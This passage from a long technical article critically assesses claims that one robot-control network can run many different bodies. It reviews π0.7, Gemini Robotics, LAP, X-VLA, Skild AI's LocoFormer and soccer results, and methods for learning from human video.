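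A score of zero doesn't show that the other models had learned nothing transferable, because a robot model trained on one convention for commands will fail completely on a robot that uses another, even if it interprets the scene correctly. The controlled comparison is better evidence. In it, using words instead of other representations roughly doubled success. It also shows that a common action format isn't enough, because the comparison models had one too.

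LAP's success is good evidence that one network can control unseen arms, but it has almost no bearing on whether the same network could control a humanoid. LAP outputs a change in hand pose, and conventional inverse kinematics works out the joint movements, so the network never has to learn how a new arm's joints move its hand. All the robots were single arms with grippers, and harder tasks still required training on the new robot. With 20 demonstrations of hanging a roll of tape on a rack, LAP got about halfway through the task on average.

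### Skild's slow and fast policies

Skild's design has two layers. A slow policy decides what the robot should do next, and a fast policy drives the joints. NVIDIA compares this to a person deciding to pick up a cup while lower parts of the nervous system manage the muscles.

If a humanoid has to fetch the kettle, the slow policy might first direct it to walk to the counter and then to grasp the handle. The fast policy keeps the robot upright throughout. When the hand lifts the kettle, the extra weight pulls the body forward, and the fast policy must adjust the torques at the ankles and hips within a fraction of a second, long before the slow policy makes its next decision. On the bolted-down tea-making arm, the slow policy could make the same decision about the handle, but the fast policy would have only seven joints to control.

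Splitting control between a slow policy and a fast one offers a way to share most task knowledge across bodies, while the fast policy handles the differences between them. The split also suits Skild's data, since video of people shows where hands go but not the torques, and simulation can supply torques in any quantity. How well this works depends on what the slow policy sends to the fast one. A hand pose or a walking direction would suit many robots, whereas a list of joint targets would tie the slow policy to one body. Skild AI doesn't specify in its post which kind of output it uses.

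Another difficulty is that the body sometimes changes the plan as well as the movements. Ai and colleagues had data of a small two-armed robot putting shirts into a paper bag, with one arm holding the bag open and the other putting the shirt in. When they gave the job to a single, larger UR5e arm, π0.7 had the arm reach over the bag and drop the shirts in from above. A slow policy that ignored the robot's body would have produced a plan that needed a second arm.

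### Laundry on the wrong robot

Modern work on pooling robot data began with Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 collection of recordings from many laboratories. Zha and colleagues point out that it still covers only a few dozen types of robot, because somebody has to own each robot and record with it. Models trained on the collection performed better because it included several robots, but for some time researchers rarely showed one robot performing a task that only another robot had practised.

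π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, is among the strongest so far. The company had collected most of its laundry data on light two-armed robots and had none from its pair of UR5e arms, which are longer, heavier industrial machines. They stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge, and they accept 20 commands a second where the company's other robots accept 50. Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to fold a T-shirt with them, with no further training.

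π0.7 succeeded 80 percent of the time and earned 85.6 percent of the available points. Each attempt could earn three points for completing the folds and up to three for the quality of the result, and only attempts that earned all six counted as successes. A second model generated pictures of what the robot's cameras should show a few seconds later, and giving π0.7 these pictures noticeably improved its score. On the small robots, operators often tilted the gripper to pin the fabric against the table, but on the UR5e, π0.7 brought the gripper straight down, which suits the larger arms better.

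For comparison, ten people tried the same task by teleoperation. They were in the top 2 percent of the company's operators by experience, with an average of 375 hours, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e, and each made three attempts without practicing first. They succeeded 80.6 percent of the time and earned 90.9 percent of the points. (A rate of 80.6 percent is impossible with 30 attempts but matches 25 successes in 31, so the reported count is probably slightly off.) With so few attempts, 80 percent is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from the low 60s to about 90 percent.

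The comparison is fair in that the people and the model were both new to this combination of robot and task. But it doesn't show that π0.7 folds as well as a person can with these arms, because the operators would presumably have improved after an afternoon of practice. The UR5e also wasn't new to π0.7, whose training data included the same arms doing other jobs, such as putting a pouch in a backpack. The result therefore shows that a skill can transfer between robots controlled by the same weights, but it doesn't test the claim that the model can control a robot it has never seen.

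Ai and colleagues put the success rate at 60 to 80 percent on unfamiliar tasks, or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, compared with more than 90 percent for many tasks in the training data. They also acknowledge that the dataset is so large that it is hard to be certain what it does or doesn't include.

### Google's three robots

Google DeepMind reported similar transfer half a year earlier in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025). One set of weights controlled a pair of light arms (ALOHA), a pair of Franka arms, and Apptronik's Apollo humanoid. The researchers tested each robot on tasks for which only another robot had provided data. Models trained on a single robot did poorly. Training on all three helped, and a method called motion transfer usually helped more.

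The team describes motion transfer as a new architecture and training recipe that lets the model form a unified understanding of motion across robots. This describes the aim but gives other laboratories little to copy. The comparisons are still informative because the researchers ran the competing models, with and without the method, in turn on the same real robots.

The next version, in July 2026, could control more kinds of body. The earlier models had moved only the humanoid's upper body, but *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the new one makes the Apollo 2 humanoid walk to a table, pick up a watering can and carry it to a shelf. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the same weights ran both a pair of Franka arms with grippers and Apollo 2 with two different types of hand.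 For robots outside the training data, Google offers a smaller model that adapts to a new two-armed body in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on 10 November. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) lists its main improvements as dexterity, reliability and safety, and InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) adds faster learning. These would make the model more useful on the robots it already runs, but they aren't evidence that it can run new kinds of robot without examples.

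### When other robots' data gets in the way

Pooling data can also make a policy worse, which researchers call negative transfer. Zheng and colleagues saw this while developing X-VLA, when they tested a model on a simulated WidowX, an arm absent from the pretraining data. The model succeeded 39.6 percent of the time when they trained it only on data for the test, but 25 percent of the time when they first pretrained it on a mix of recordings from other robots.

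Data from other robots became useful once Zheng and colleagues changed how they trained on it. They converted all the actions to the same hand-pose format, had the model predict 30 points along the next four seconds of motion instead of every small movement, and shuffled the data so that no robot dominated a stretch of training. These changes raised the success rate from 25 to 50 percent. After further changes, including soft prompts and a larger model, it reached 95.8 percent.

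Negative transfer happens easily because a network that can't tell two situations apart tends to average the right answers. If one robot should approach a shirt with its gripper tilted by 40 degrees and another should come straight down, a network that can't tell which robot it is controlling may choose 20 degrees, which is wrong for both. The same thing can happen with a single type of robot. Ai and colleagues trained versions of π0.7 on growing shares of their laundry data, from the best 30 percent to all of it. As they added sloppier recordings, performance kept improving if the data was labeled for speed and quality, but could get worse if it wasn't.

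Data from other robots may also add little. In Google's tests, ALOHA, which already had a large dataset, benefited least from it until the researchers used motion transfer. The humanoid, which had the least data, benefited most. But motion transfer itself helped the humanoid less than it helped the other robots, and the researchers suspect that the method works less well when the bodies differ more.

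This is awkward for Skild because a robot that is short of data has the most to gain from other bodies, but an unusual robot is likely to be short of data precisely because few others resemble it. A bigger model doesn't automatically fix the problem. When Zha and colleagues took a model with a conventional action format and enlarged it from 4 to 27 billion parameters, its errors on held-out data soon stopped falling and then rose. LAP's errors kept falling, so whether a bigger model can use mixed data at all seems to depend on the action format.

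Zha and colleagues also found that most of the open models failed on a standard Franka setup, even though plenty of public data exists for it. The only one that worked had extra training on that setup. Many models claimed to control several robots therefore need separate tuning for each, which makes their claim close to the same-design claim.

### How many brains does Skild have?

Skild has published research on walking robots with bodies missing from the training data. Its evidence on handling objects does not include a test on a new body without examples. In January it was fine-tuning its model with up to an hour of robot data per skill, and NVIDIA credits Skild's humanoids with 60 to 80 percent task performance "within hours of data collection". The claim that S1 learns from a video with its weights unchanged concerns new tasks, not new bodies.

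In August 2026, Deepak Pathak told Wessling that the Skild brain can work on anything from a quadruped to a humanoid or a static arm, and that humanoids can lose the use of a limb and adapt as they move. But Wessling reports that those results came from an earlier version of the model, and Skild had not yet had time to scale S1 to humanoids.

So in August the company's best-known results came from at least two models. One coped with broken limbs, and another learned to repot a plant from a video. No public result shows a single set of weights doing both, and "one brain" at that point described a line of research and a plan to combine it in one model. Skild may well succeed. Lack of time is a common reason why a new model doesn't do everything its predecessor did, and Google's July model shows that one set of weights can control both walking and handling objects on at least one humanoid.

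The difference affects Skild's data flywheel. If arms and humanoids run separate models, what an arm learns in a warehouse doesn't reach a humanoid until Skild trains the humanoid's model on that data. Skild could still train several models on one shared dataset, and perhaps that is enough to make the business work.

Skild could settle the matter fairly simply by loading the same weights onto an arm, a quadruped and a humanoid, giving each a few tasks, and publishing the success rates beside those of models trained for each robot alone. It could then test its claim about unseen robots on one that had contributed no training data. On present evidence, Google has shown more than Skild about using one set of weights to handle objects with different robots, although all the robots in its tests have two arms.

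### A drone, a rubber arm and too many motors

The claim that one network can control any machine is harder to test, because no list of successes could prove it. It is easier to look for machines that the methods above can't handle.

A drone has no hand, so hand poses are meaningless for it, and a superset of arm and leg joints has no slots for its rotors. Designers can add those slots if they expect drones. In 2024, Ria Doshi and colleagues used one policy for manipulation, navigation, walking and flying, which supports the claim that the same weights can control different bodies. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned X-VLA for a simulated driving benchmark, where it scored 87.3 against 81.7 for the best earlier model they list, which supports the claim that the same design can. A model that had controlled only arms and legs would have to learn what rotors do while the drone was falling. It could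 avoid this by sending directions to the drone's own flight controller, but then the flight controller would be handling the body-specific control.

A soft robot raises a more basic problem because it may have no joints. A silicone arm that bends as pumps fill its air chambers has no joint angles to measure. Its commands are pressures, and the same pressure can bend it differently depending on what it touches. LAP's "move left 5 cm" could still be an instruction for the tip, but converting it into pressures requires a different calculation from the standard one for rigid arms. Skild's slow policy might work on such a robot, but its fast policy outputs joint angles and torques, which the robot couldn't use.

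Even an ordinary humanoid can need more outputs than a fixed format allows. The hands in Google's demonstration have 22 degrees of freedom each, so a body with 29 joints and two such hands needs 73 outputs. A format with 64 slots would be nine short. The designers could link the fingers so that one number closes several at once, but the hands would lose some dexterity. They could also widen the output layer and train it, but that would change the weights for the new body. A third option is to treat every joint as a separate item, as a language model treats words, so that the network can produce a longer list for a bigger robot. The network would still have to determine what each extra motor does.

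## Adapting to a body the model has never seen

A robot can find out what an unfamiliar motor does by moving it and measuring what happens. LocoFormer, the September 2025 research behind Skild's omni-bodied claim, relies on this method. Liu and colleagues give the network no description of the robot. The network sends target angles to a shared, padded list of joints and keeps a record of those commands and the readings that follow. Its next commands depend on that record, so the same weights can control a heavy two-legged robot and a light four-legged one quite differently.

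### Inventing the robots

All training happened in simulation. A program generated bipeds, quadrupeds, wheeled bipeds and wheeled quadrupeds. It gave each robot a random set and order of joints, and random masses, centres of mass, joint limits and control gains (which set how hard a motor pushes towards its target angle). Liu and colleagues didn't copy the measurements of any robot on the market. Skild AI says it trained on 100,000 robots for a millennium of simulated time, which, if taken literally, averages less than four days per robot.

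Domain randomization is usually used to help a policy transfer from simulation to reality. Here it also makes the simulated robots more varied, so a policy trained on enough bodies should be able to handle a real robot as one more variation. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) lists the ranges used for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot weighing 15.7 kilograms. Motor strength varied from 50 to 150 percent of normal, the trunk was up to 3 kilograms lighter or 7 kilograms heavier, and ground friction ranged from 0.05, which is slicker than most ice, to 2.0.

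But randomization forces a policy to compromise between conditions it can't distinguish, such as strong and weak motors. If it can't distinguish slippery ground from rough ground, it has to walk cautiously on both. Earlier walking policies typically had only a few hundred milliseconds of history, so engineers kept the randomization ranges narrow. Liu and colleagues widened the ranges and gave the network a much longer memory so that it could infer the conditions it was operating in.

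### Rewarding what a fall can teach

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. LocoFormer's reward is mainly for moving at the commanded speed. The policy also earns a bonus for every step it stays up, and loses points for high torque and sudden joint accelerations.

The speed reward has a standard form. *One Policy to Run Them All* (Bohlinger, Czechmanowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a similar project, uses exp(−|v − c|² / 0.25), where v is the robot's velocity and c is the commanded velocity, both in metres per second. If the command is 1 metre per second, a robot walking at 0.9 earns 0.96 and one walking at 0.5 earns 0.37.

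What sets LocoFormer apart is the period over which it adds up the reward. A trial runs from a standing start until the robot falls or time runs out. Ordinary training treats each trial separately, so a fall is only a loss. Liu and colleagues give the policy several trials in a row on the same robot, let it keep its memory between them, and train it to maximize

J(π) = E [ Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ Σₜ γ^(t + Hᵢ₋₁) R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

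The formula adds up the reward R from every step *t* of every trial *i* when the policy gets *k* trials on a randomly chosen robot. Here s is the robot's state and a is its action. Hᵢ₋₁ is the number of steps used before trial *i* began, and γ is a number slightly below 1, so later reward counts for a little less. E is the average over all the robots and all the ways the trials could go.

Suppose a policy scores one point for each second it stays up, in three trials of up to ten seconds, and ignore γ. A cautious policy that lasts four seconds every time scores 12 points. Another policy makes a bold movement at the start and falls after two seconds, but uses what happened to last five seconds in the second trial and the full ten in the third. It scores 17. Training on single trials would favour the cautious policy, but training on the total favours the one that learns, so nobody has to program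 the learning.

Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed number of trials with a random number of seconds of practice, during which the policy could fall any number of times before a final trial. When that number was zero, the policy had to cope without practice. They began training with short trials and little practice time, to teach the policy to adapt, and later lengthened both to prepare it for real robots.

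### Eighteen seconds of memory

A fall is useful only if the network retains information about it. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, compares the current moment directly with earlier ones. The computation needed to do this over a whole sequence grows with the square of its length, and a robot that takes 50 commands a second generates 250 moments in five seconds.

Transformer-XL, a design from language modelling, keeps the cost down by cutting the record into segments. LocoFormer's segments are 128 steps long, or about 2.6 seconds. While the network processes one segment, each layer can also use the results that the layer below stored for the previous segment. Those results already contain information from the segment before that, so every added layer reaches one segment further back. With six layers, the network can reach six earlier segments plus the current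 one:

(6 + 1) × 128 = 896 steps, and 896 / 50 ≈ 18 seconds

The 2026 survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* distinguishes context that summarizes the current attempt from context that retains information from earlier ones. LocoFormer keeps both in the same memory. Neither kind of context changes the weights, so the network loses whatever it has learned about a robot when that memory is erased.

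Memory size limits this kind of learning. A network with these dimensions can't use anything that happened more than 18 seconds ago, although Skild AI wrote that its model adapts within "milliseconds to minutes". Learning from earlier trials works best when the trials are short, as they are when a robot keeps falling over. Even after adapting, the policy has to keep inferring its body from recent movement.

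### Ten robots it hadn't trained on

Liu and colleagues first tested LocoFormer on simulated models of ten real robots that were not in its training set: five bipeds, three quadrupeds and two robots with wheels. Each robot had to travel towards a random goal in 1,000 environments with rough ground and heavy randomization. A score of 1 means the robot covered the whole distance. The table gives the average for all ten robots and the scores for three of them.

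| Policy | All ten | G1 (humanoid) | TRON1 (biped without ankles) | A1 (quadruped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, zero-shot | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| LocoFormer after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Specialist trained on that robot | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Short memory, told the body's kinematics | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Recurrent network | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.46 |

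On average, LocoFormer did almost as well on an unfamiliar robot as a policy trained only on that robot. Practice helped most on TRON1, which has no ankles to balance with.

The recurrent network had the same training as LocoFormer, on the same 100,000 bodies, but scored below 0.1 on four of the five bipeds. It compresses everything that has happened into a fixed-size summary that it rewrites at every step, while a transformer can look up particular earlier moments. The low scores are a problem for Skild's explanation that having to control so many bodies forces a network to adapt, because the network also needs a memory suited to adapting.

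The short-memory policy received an exact description of the robot's kinematics (the layout of its joints and links) but could look back only 64 steps, or 1.3 seconds. It matched LocoFormer on the A1 and came close on most of the other robots. About four-fifths of its shortfall came from TRON1, the wheeled TRON1 and the Berkeley Humanoid. An accurate description is therefore often enough, but it doesn't make up for a short memory on robots that are hard to balance. Because the two policies differ in both memory length and whether they receive a description, the comparison can't show whether a policy with a description and a long memory would beat LocoFormer.

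Liu and colleagues also examined the network's internal activity while it controlled four kinds of humanoid. For the first second, the average activity in one layer was similar for all four, but by five seconds it had separated into a distinct cluster for each robot. This is good evidence that the network identifies the body it is controlling, rather than using one very robust way of walking for all of them.

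The score measures only progress towards the goal. A robot that stamps, wobbles and wastes energy gets full marks if it arrives.

### Locked knees and missing shins

Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer on four real Unitree robots: the G1 and H1 humanoids, the Go2, and the Go2-W, which has wheels on its feet. It controlled all four without retraining, and also ran the Go2 and Go2-W upright on their rear legs. They then changed the robots' bodies.

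- **Locked knee.** They fixed one of the Go2's knees in software while the robot was walking. It tipped forward, then shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking again after 2 to 3 seconds.
- **Cut legs.** They removed the lower part of the robot's legs, which took away four degrees of freedom. At first the robot stepped on the spot. After 7 to 8 seconds it began to swing its thighs much further and moved forward on the stumps. (A caption in the same paper says that this took tens of seconds.) According to Skild AI, a controller trained only for this robot flipped over.
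- **Jammed wheels.** When they disabled the wheels of the Go2-W as it rolled along, it started walking. It went back to rolling when the wheels worked again.
- **Stilts.** With stilts attached, the robot's legs were longer relative to its body than any in training. It took a few unsteady steps and then walked normally.

The hardest case was the quadruped in Skild's September post that learned to stand upright. The robot had no ankle motors and, when upright, touched the ground at a single point on each leg, so at first it fell before the policy could adapt to its body. By the third trial it could balance and walk on two legs, and it withstood pushes and added weight.

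That third trial is the only one Liu and colleagues number in their tests on real robots. They don't report how many times they tried each change or how often the robot recovered. The tests show that these recoveries are possible, but not how reliable they are.

The changes were also closer to the policy's training than they look. It hadn't trained on three-legged robots, but it had trained with widely varying joint limits, and a locked knee is a joint whose limits allow no movement. Similarly, a dead wheel is close to a wheel with a very weak motor. Cutting off the lower legs and adding stilts went further beyond the training.

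### Do more bodies help?

Liu and colleagues varied the number of processors and network layers, but they didn't publish a comparison of training on 100, 1,000 and 100,000 robots. Other researchers have made a similar comparison.

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,012 generated humanoids, quadrupeds and six-legged robots. The researchers trained an expert policy for each robot by reinforcement learning, then trained one network to imitate the experts. They held back a fifth of the robots for testing and varied how many of the rest the network trained on.

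Training on more bodies gave better control of new ones. In the same experiment, when the researchers kept only 5 percent of the bodies and added more data from each, performance quickly stopped improving. This supports Skild's view that the number of bodies matters more than the hours recorded on each one. But for quadrupeds and six-legged robots, the benefit of adding bodies levelled off at around 100. Only the humanoids, which fall over more easily, were still improving when the researchers had used all their training robots.

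If 100 bodies are enough for quadrupeds, it isn't clear what the other tens of thousands in Skild's training set contribute. They may well help, because the scaling study kept mass distribution and joint damping fixed within each family and gave the network a description of each robot. LocoFormer's training bodies varied in more ways, and the model had to infer all of those differences. Still, the figure of 100,000 reflects how easily a program can generate robots more than how many a policy needs.

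Policies trained on only a few bodies perform erratically on new ones. In *H-Zero*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies on small sets of real humanoid designs and measured how much of a full run each new robot completed before falling. A policy trained on two humanoids kept the Booster T1 up for 99 percent of the run and the PND Adam Lite for 12 percent. Adding a third humanoid raised the Adam to 78 percent but lowered the T1 to 54 percent. The policy from the best training set averaged 81 percent on new robots, and half an hour of fine-tuning fixed most of the failures.

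Lin and colleagues also found that too much randomization hurts performance. Doubling the usual ranges raised the average on new robots from 53 to 58 percent, but quadrupling them lowered it to 47 percent. Their network used only the last five steps of history. The drop fits the argument that a policy with a short memory can't make use of very wide variation, but they didn't test a long memory for comparison.

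### Telling the policy about its body

The main alternative to LocoFormer is to describe the robot to the network. Bohlinger and colleagues give their network a list of facts about each joint, such as its position, axis of rotation and torque limit. The network processes the joints one at a time and combines the results, so it can accept any number of joints without padding. After training on 16 robots, it controlled a quadruped it hadn't trained on, the MAB Honey Badger, on pavement and grass, though with a worse gait than on two robots from its training set.

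Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion*, trained one policy on randomized humanoids and gave it a map of how each robot's joints connect. Like H-Zero, it had only five steps of history. In simulation, none of the 12 new humanoids fell, and the policy earned about 85 percent as much reward as specialists did. It also worked on seven real humanoids. A policy can therefore control an unfamiliar robot without a long memory, provided that the robot is intact and the policy is given an accurate description of it.

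Xue and colleagues also measured the gap between simulation and reality, which Liu and colleagues didn't. They told each of the seven robots to walk at 0.6 metres per second for ten seconds and compared the speed error with that in simulation. For the Unitree G1 with 23 joints, the error rose from 0.051 metres per second in simulation to 0.065 in reality, or 27 percent. For the Dobot Atom, a full-size humanoid, it rose from 0.063 to 0.131, or 108 percent. The same policy therefore transferred much better to the G1 than to the Atom, and the researchers suspect that the larger robots' gears and looser joints are responsible. Even the worst error was small enough for the robot to keep walking.

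A description of the body goes out of date when something breaks, so Li and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the body's properties from the last 20 steps and pass them to the walking policy. The estimates settled within 0.4 seconds of a change. On a real Go2, the system coped with a fully locked leg and with a load of 5 kilograms, about a third of the robot's weight. In simulation, it clearly outperformed a policy that goes straight from history to action, as LocoFormer does, though the researchers used their own policy for this comparison, not LocoFormer itself.

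They argue that the direct approach needs several seconds of history and is slow and expensive to train. But their own approach requires an engineer to decide in advance what can go wrong. The second network estimates joint limits, torque limits and the mass of the trunk on a single model of robot, and cannot represent a missing shin. LocoFormer doesn't need a list of possible failures. For a company that runs one kind of robot and knows how it usually fails, explicit estimates are probably the better choice. Skild's approach makes more sense for a robot that nobody has measured, or for damage that nobody predicted.

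### How unfamiliar were the robots?

Liu and colleagues describe LocoFormer as able to control any kind of robot body, but every robot they tested, and every robot their program generated for training, had two or four legs, with or without wheels. Some test robots did differ from the generated ones in their details. The Berkeley Humanoid's hips have two tilted joints, where the generated bipeds had at most one, and the G1 has offset joint axes that the generator couldn't produce. LocoFormer scored 0.98 and 0.96 on them, respectively. It has not controlled a six-legged robot, a snake robot or an arm. The evidence supports the claim that LocoFormer can control new designs within familiar families of robots, which is already useful. Bohlinger and colleagues, whose training set was far smaller, listed controlling robots completely outside that set as an unsolved problem.

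Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people had to design the program that generates the robots, and that this could be hard to do for other kinds of task. They suggest that language models might take over the work. Xue and colleagues found that when they treated each body part as a simple box and scaled its mass, the resulting policies worked on only a few humanoids, so they restricted their program to combinations of mass and shape that a solid object could have.

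Training LocoFormer also took 500 times as much computing as training a specialist for one robot. Liu and colleagues divide this by 100,000 robots and get 0.5 percent of a specialist's computing for each. That saving depends on having 100,000 kinds of robot to control. A company with 20 kinds would use 25 times as much computing as it would to train 20 specialists, and it would break even at 500 kinds. However, engineers also have to tune each specialist by hand, and a specialist may fail when a leg breaks.

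### From walking to handling objects

Liu and colleagues expect the method to work for other skills wherever a simulator can supply enough data. But walking suits it unusually well, because the feet touch the ground at a few points, the joint readings give the policy most of the information it needs, and one reward, for moving at the right speed, works for every robot.

Making tea differs in each respect. The fingers touch the kettle's handle over small areas that shift as the weight moves, so Goldberg's objection about tiny errors in friction applies fully. The joint readings don't show where the mug is, so the policy has to learn about the objects from the cameras while it learns about its body from the motors. Someone also has to write a reward function for making tea.

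Simulators are improving. NVIDIA says most physics engines give up speed for realism, and that it designed its Newton engine, which reached version 1.0 in 2026, to offer both. According to NVIDIA, Skild uses Newton in its reinforcement learning. Cameras aren't a fundamental obstacle either. Skild AI's *One Model, Any Scenario* describes a fast policy that controls a walking robot directly from images and joint readings.

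A harder problem is that LocoFormer learns from failure, which can do damage in a kitchen. The robot that stood up on its third try could start again after each fall, but a robot that misjudges a full kettle spills boiling water and begins its second trial on a wet counter. Kitchen tasks also take longer, so eighteen seconds covers several falls but only a fraction of one attempt at making tea.

Control of the body itself is probably the easiest part of the recipe to transfer. An arm could learn in simulation to reach any position with unfamiliar links and motors, without touching anything. A kettle in its gripper would then be an added load, like the weights that Liu and colleagues attached to walking robots. This control would suit Skild's fast policy, while the slow policy would deal with kettles and mugs. Skild hasn't published such a test on an arm.

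The Qwen Team's *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a related approach to handling objects, in which a policy uses the record of its current attempt as a clue to which robot it is controlling. The policy learned from about 38,100 hours of real and synthetic demonstrations, not from trial and error. It works on four types of real robot, and the team also reports transfer to robots for which it had no training examples. But it combines this mechanism with a common action format and with movements measured relative to the camera, so its overall results don't show how much the record contributes. Demonstrations also contain few failures, so they give a policy less opportunity to learn what to do when a motor stops responding, which LocoFormer learned from millions of simulated mishaps.

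### A hundred and forty years of soccer

In September 2026, Skild AI reported that its S1 model had learned soccer through reinforcement learning in simulation. The model trained by self-play, competing against recent versions of itself, so its opponents improved as it did. Its only objective was to score, and it learned to dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle because these skills led to goals. The company trained the policy on 140 years of simulated play, then transferred it to a real humanoid, which played against a person.

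A total of 140 years would take under two weeks to accumulate if 4,096 matches, a common number of copies in this kind of training, ran in parallel at normal speed. Skild hasn't published how many it actually ran in parallel or how much computing it used.

*Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (Humanoids Daily, 2026) explains that before self-play, S1 practised drills such as kicking and dribbling at different speeds. Each drill had its own reward and used a human movement as a reference. Takahashi (2026), in *Skild AI teaches S1 robot to play soccer*, reports that there were no human demonstrations, but this applies only to the self-play that followed. Skild presents self-play as a way past the limits of human data, and the policy may have found its own tactics, but it started from human ways of moving the ball.

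It is also unclear what S1 contributed. Skild calls the result evidence of what a strong base model can learn, yet it also says the policy could barely walk in its first simulated months. Skild hasn't published a comparison with a soccer policy trained from scratch. In work published in 2024, Google DeepMind trained one-on-one soccer policies in simulation without starting from a robot foundation model, then transferred them to real miniature humanoids.

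The result shows that a policy trained in simulation can control a full humanoid as it runs, kicks, falls and gets up while an opponent interferes. This is harder to transfer from simulation than steady walking, and it includes contact with an object, though a kick is brief and a ball is much simpler to simulate than a tea bag. The result doesn't test adaptation to an unknown body. The footage shows a Unitree G1, and Skild reports no matches on any other machine.

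Skild hasn't published scores or success rates either. For comparison, *Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that a G1 succeeded with 91.3 percent of its kicks, with the ball in different positions, in changing light and while people disturbed the robot. The task was narrower because the system learned by copying human kicks and didn't have to beat an opponent, but other laboratories can try to improve on that result.

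## Turning human video into robot training data

Human video already shows chores that someone would otherwise have to build one by one in a simulator. But a policy learns by comparing its output with a recorded action, and a video of a person contains no action that a robot could carry out. Skild's fourth premise is that a model can learn from human video despite this. Researchers have tried at least six ways to do this.

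### What one clip contains

Suppose a woman with a camera on her head pours tea from a pot into a mug. The video shows the pot, the mug and roughly where each one is. It also shows the order of the steps: she takes the handle with her right hand, holds the lid with her left, then lifts and tilts the pot to pour. The path of her hand is visible too, as is the result, a full mug on a dry table.

The clip doesn't record how much the pot weighs, how hard she grips it, or the slight slip of the handle that makes her tighten her grip. It also doesn't record the torques at her shoulder and elbow, though these would be little use to a robot whose arm has a different weight. The handle hides some of her fingers, and a flat image shows the direction from the camera to her hand more reliably than the distance.

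Wearable cameras also cause problems. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026) explains that the picture swings and blurs when the wearer turns her head, that hands and held objects hide the points of contact, and that objects leave the picture and come back. It also reports that current models name visible objects better than they interpret actions. Changing a single verb in a description, such as "take" to "put", can mislead even large models, so automatic labels for the steps may be wrong.

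Even a perfect record of her movements wouldn't be enough to control a robot, because the robot's body and cameras differ from hers. This difference is called the embodiment gap. She can hook four fingers through the pot's handle, but a two-fingered gripper has to pinch it, so the pot may swing. Her arm can reach places that the robot's can't. The robot also sees a gripper where the video shows a hand, often has cameras on its wrists, and may view the table from a different height.

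Better measurement can close only part of this gap. In *EgoLAP* (2026), Zha, Grover and colleagues point out that the same task may require different motions on different bodies. A one-armed robot can't hold the lid while it pours, so it needs a different plan, as did the single arm that bagged shirts.

### Three kinds of human recording

"Human video" can mean recordings of very different quality, and a result obtained with one kind may not hold for another.

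| Recording | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Internet video, such as a tea tutorial | Pictures, often with cuts and changes of angle | Measured camera and hand positions, force, touch |
| Egocentric video with tracked hands | Pictures, camera movement, 3D hand positions | Force, touch |
| Recordings from sensor gloves or hand-held grippers | Finger or gripper positions, sometimes force or touch | The robot's arm, and often natural behaviour |

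In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) call video with hand tracking "embodied" and contrast it with the kind of video found on YouTube. They avoided gloves and hand-held grippers because people find it hard to work naturally with them.

Some datasets don't fit a single row of the table. Ego4D, a widely used public collection, has 3,670 hours of head-camera video from 931 people, but software has to estimate their hand positions afterwards. Researchers often use far less video than is available. Zha and Grover's team points out that two well-known methods each used only about ten minutes of human video made for the task. Good results from so little purpose-made video are weak evidence of what robots can learn from millions of tutorials.

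In its January post, Skild names both head-camera footage and instructional YouTube videos as sources. NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI* describes Skild's source as human videos from the internet. Generalist's half a million hours came from wearable devices, so its results support the bottom row of the table but not the top one.

### Learning what to look at and where to grab

The least ambitious method uses human video only to train a robot's vision. Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, whose co-authors include Skild's president, Abhinav Gupta, trained a network on Ego4D to turn each image into a list of numbers called features. Its training had three parts:

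- Frames close together in time had to get more similar features than frames far apart or from different videos. This favours features that track gradual change, such as the level of tea in the mug.
- A second network used the features of an early and a later frame to score how far the clip had progressed towards its written description. The score had to rise during the clip and be higher for the right description than for a wrong one, which favours features of the pot and mug.
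- A penalty pushed the numbers towards zero, which discourages features of irrelevant things such as the wallpaper.

Nair and colleagues then froze this network and trained a small policy on a few robot demonstrations, with the network's features and the robot's joint readings as input. R3M's features helped the robot recognize objects such as a teapot and learn more from the few demonstrations, but it learned how to move those objects only from that robot data.

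Gupta and Deepak Pathak, now Skild's chief executive, extracted more information from video in earlier work with Shikhar Bahl, *Human-to-Robot Imitation in the Wild* (2022). A person performs a task, such as opening a drawer, in front of a depth camera. The method, WHIRL, finds the hand in each frame, estimates the wrist's rotation and detects when the hand touches something. It then records where contact begins and ends, and a point in between. It uses the depth image to convert these points into positions for the robot's gripper, and the period of contact to determine when to close the gripper.

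When the robot followed the waypoints directly, it opened and closed drawers about 43 percent of the time and doors about 40 percent. The robot then practised by trying small variations, and the program used the best attempts to guide the next round. After practice, success rose to 83 percent for drawers and 92 percent for doors.

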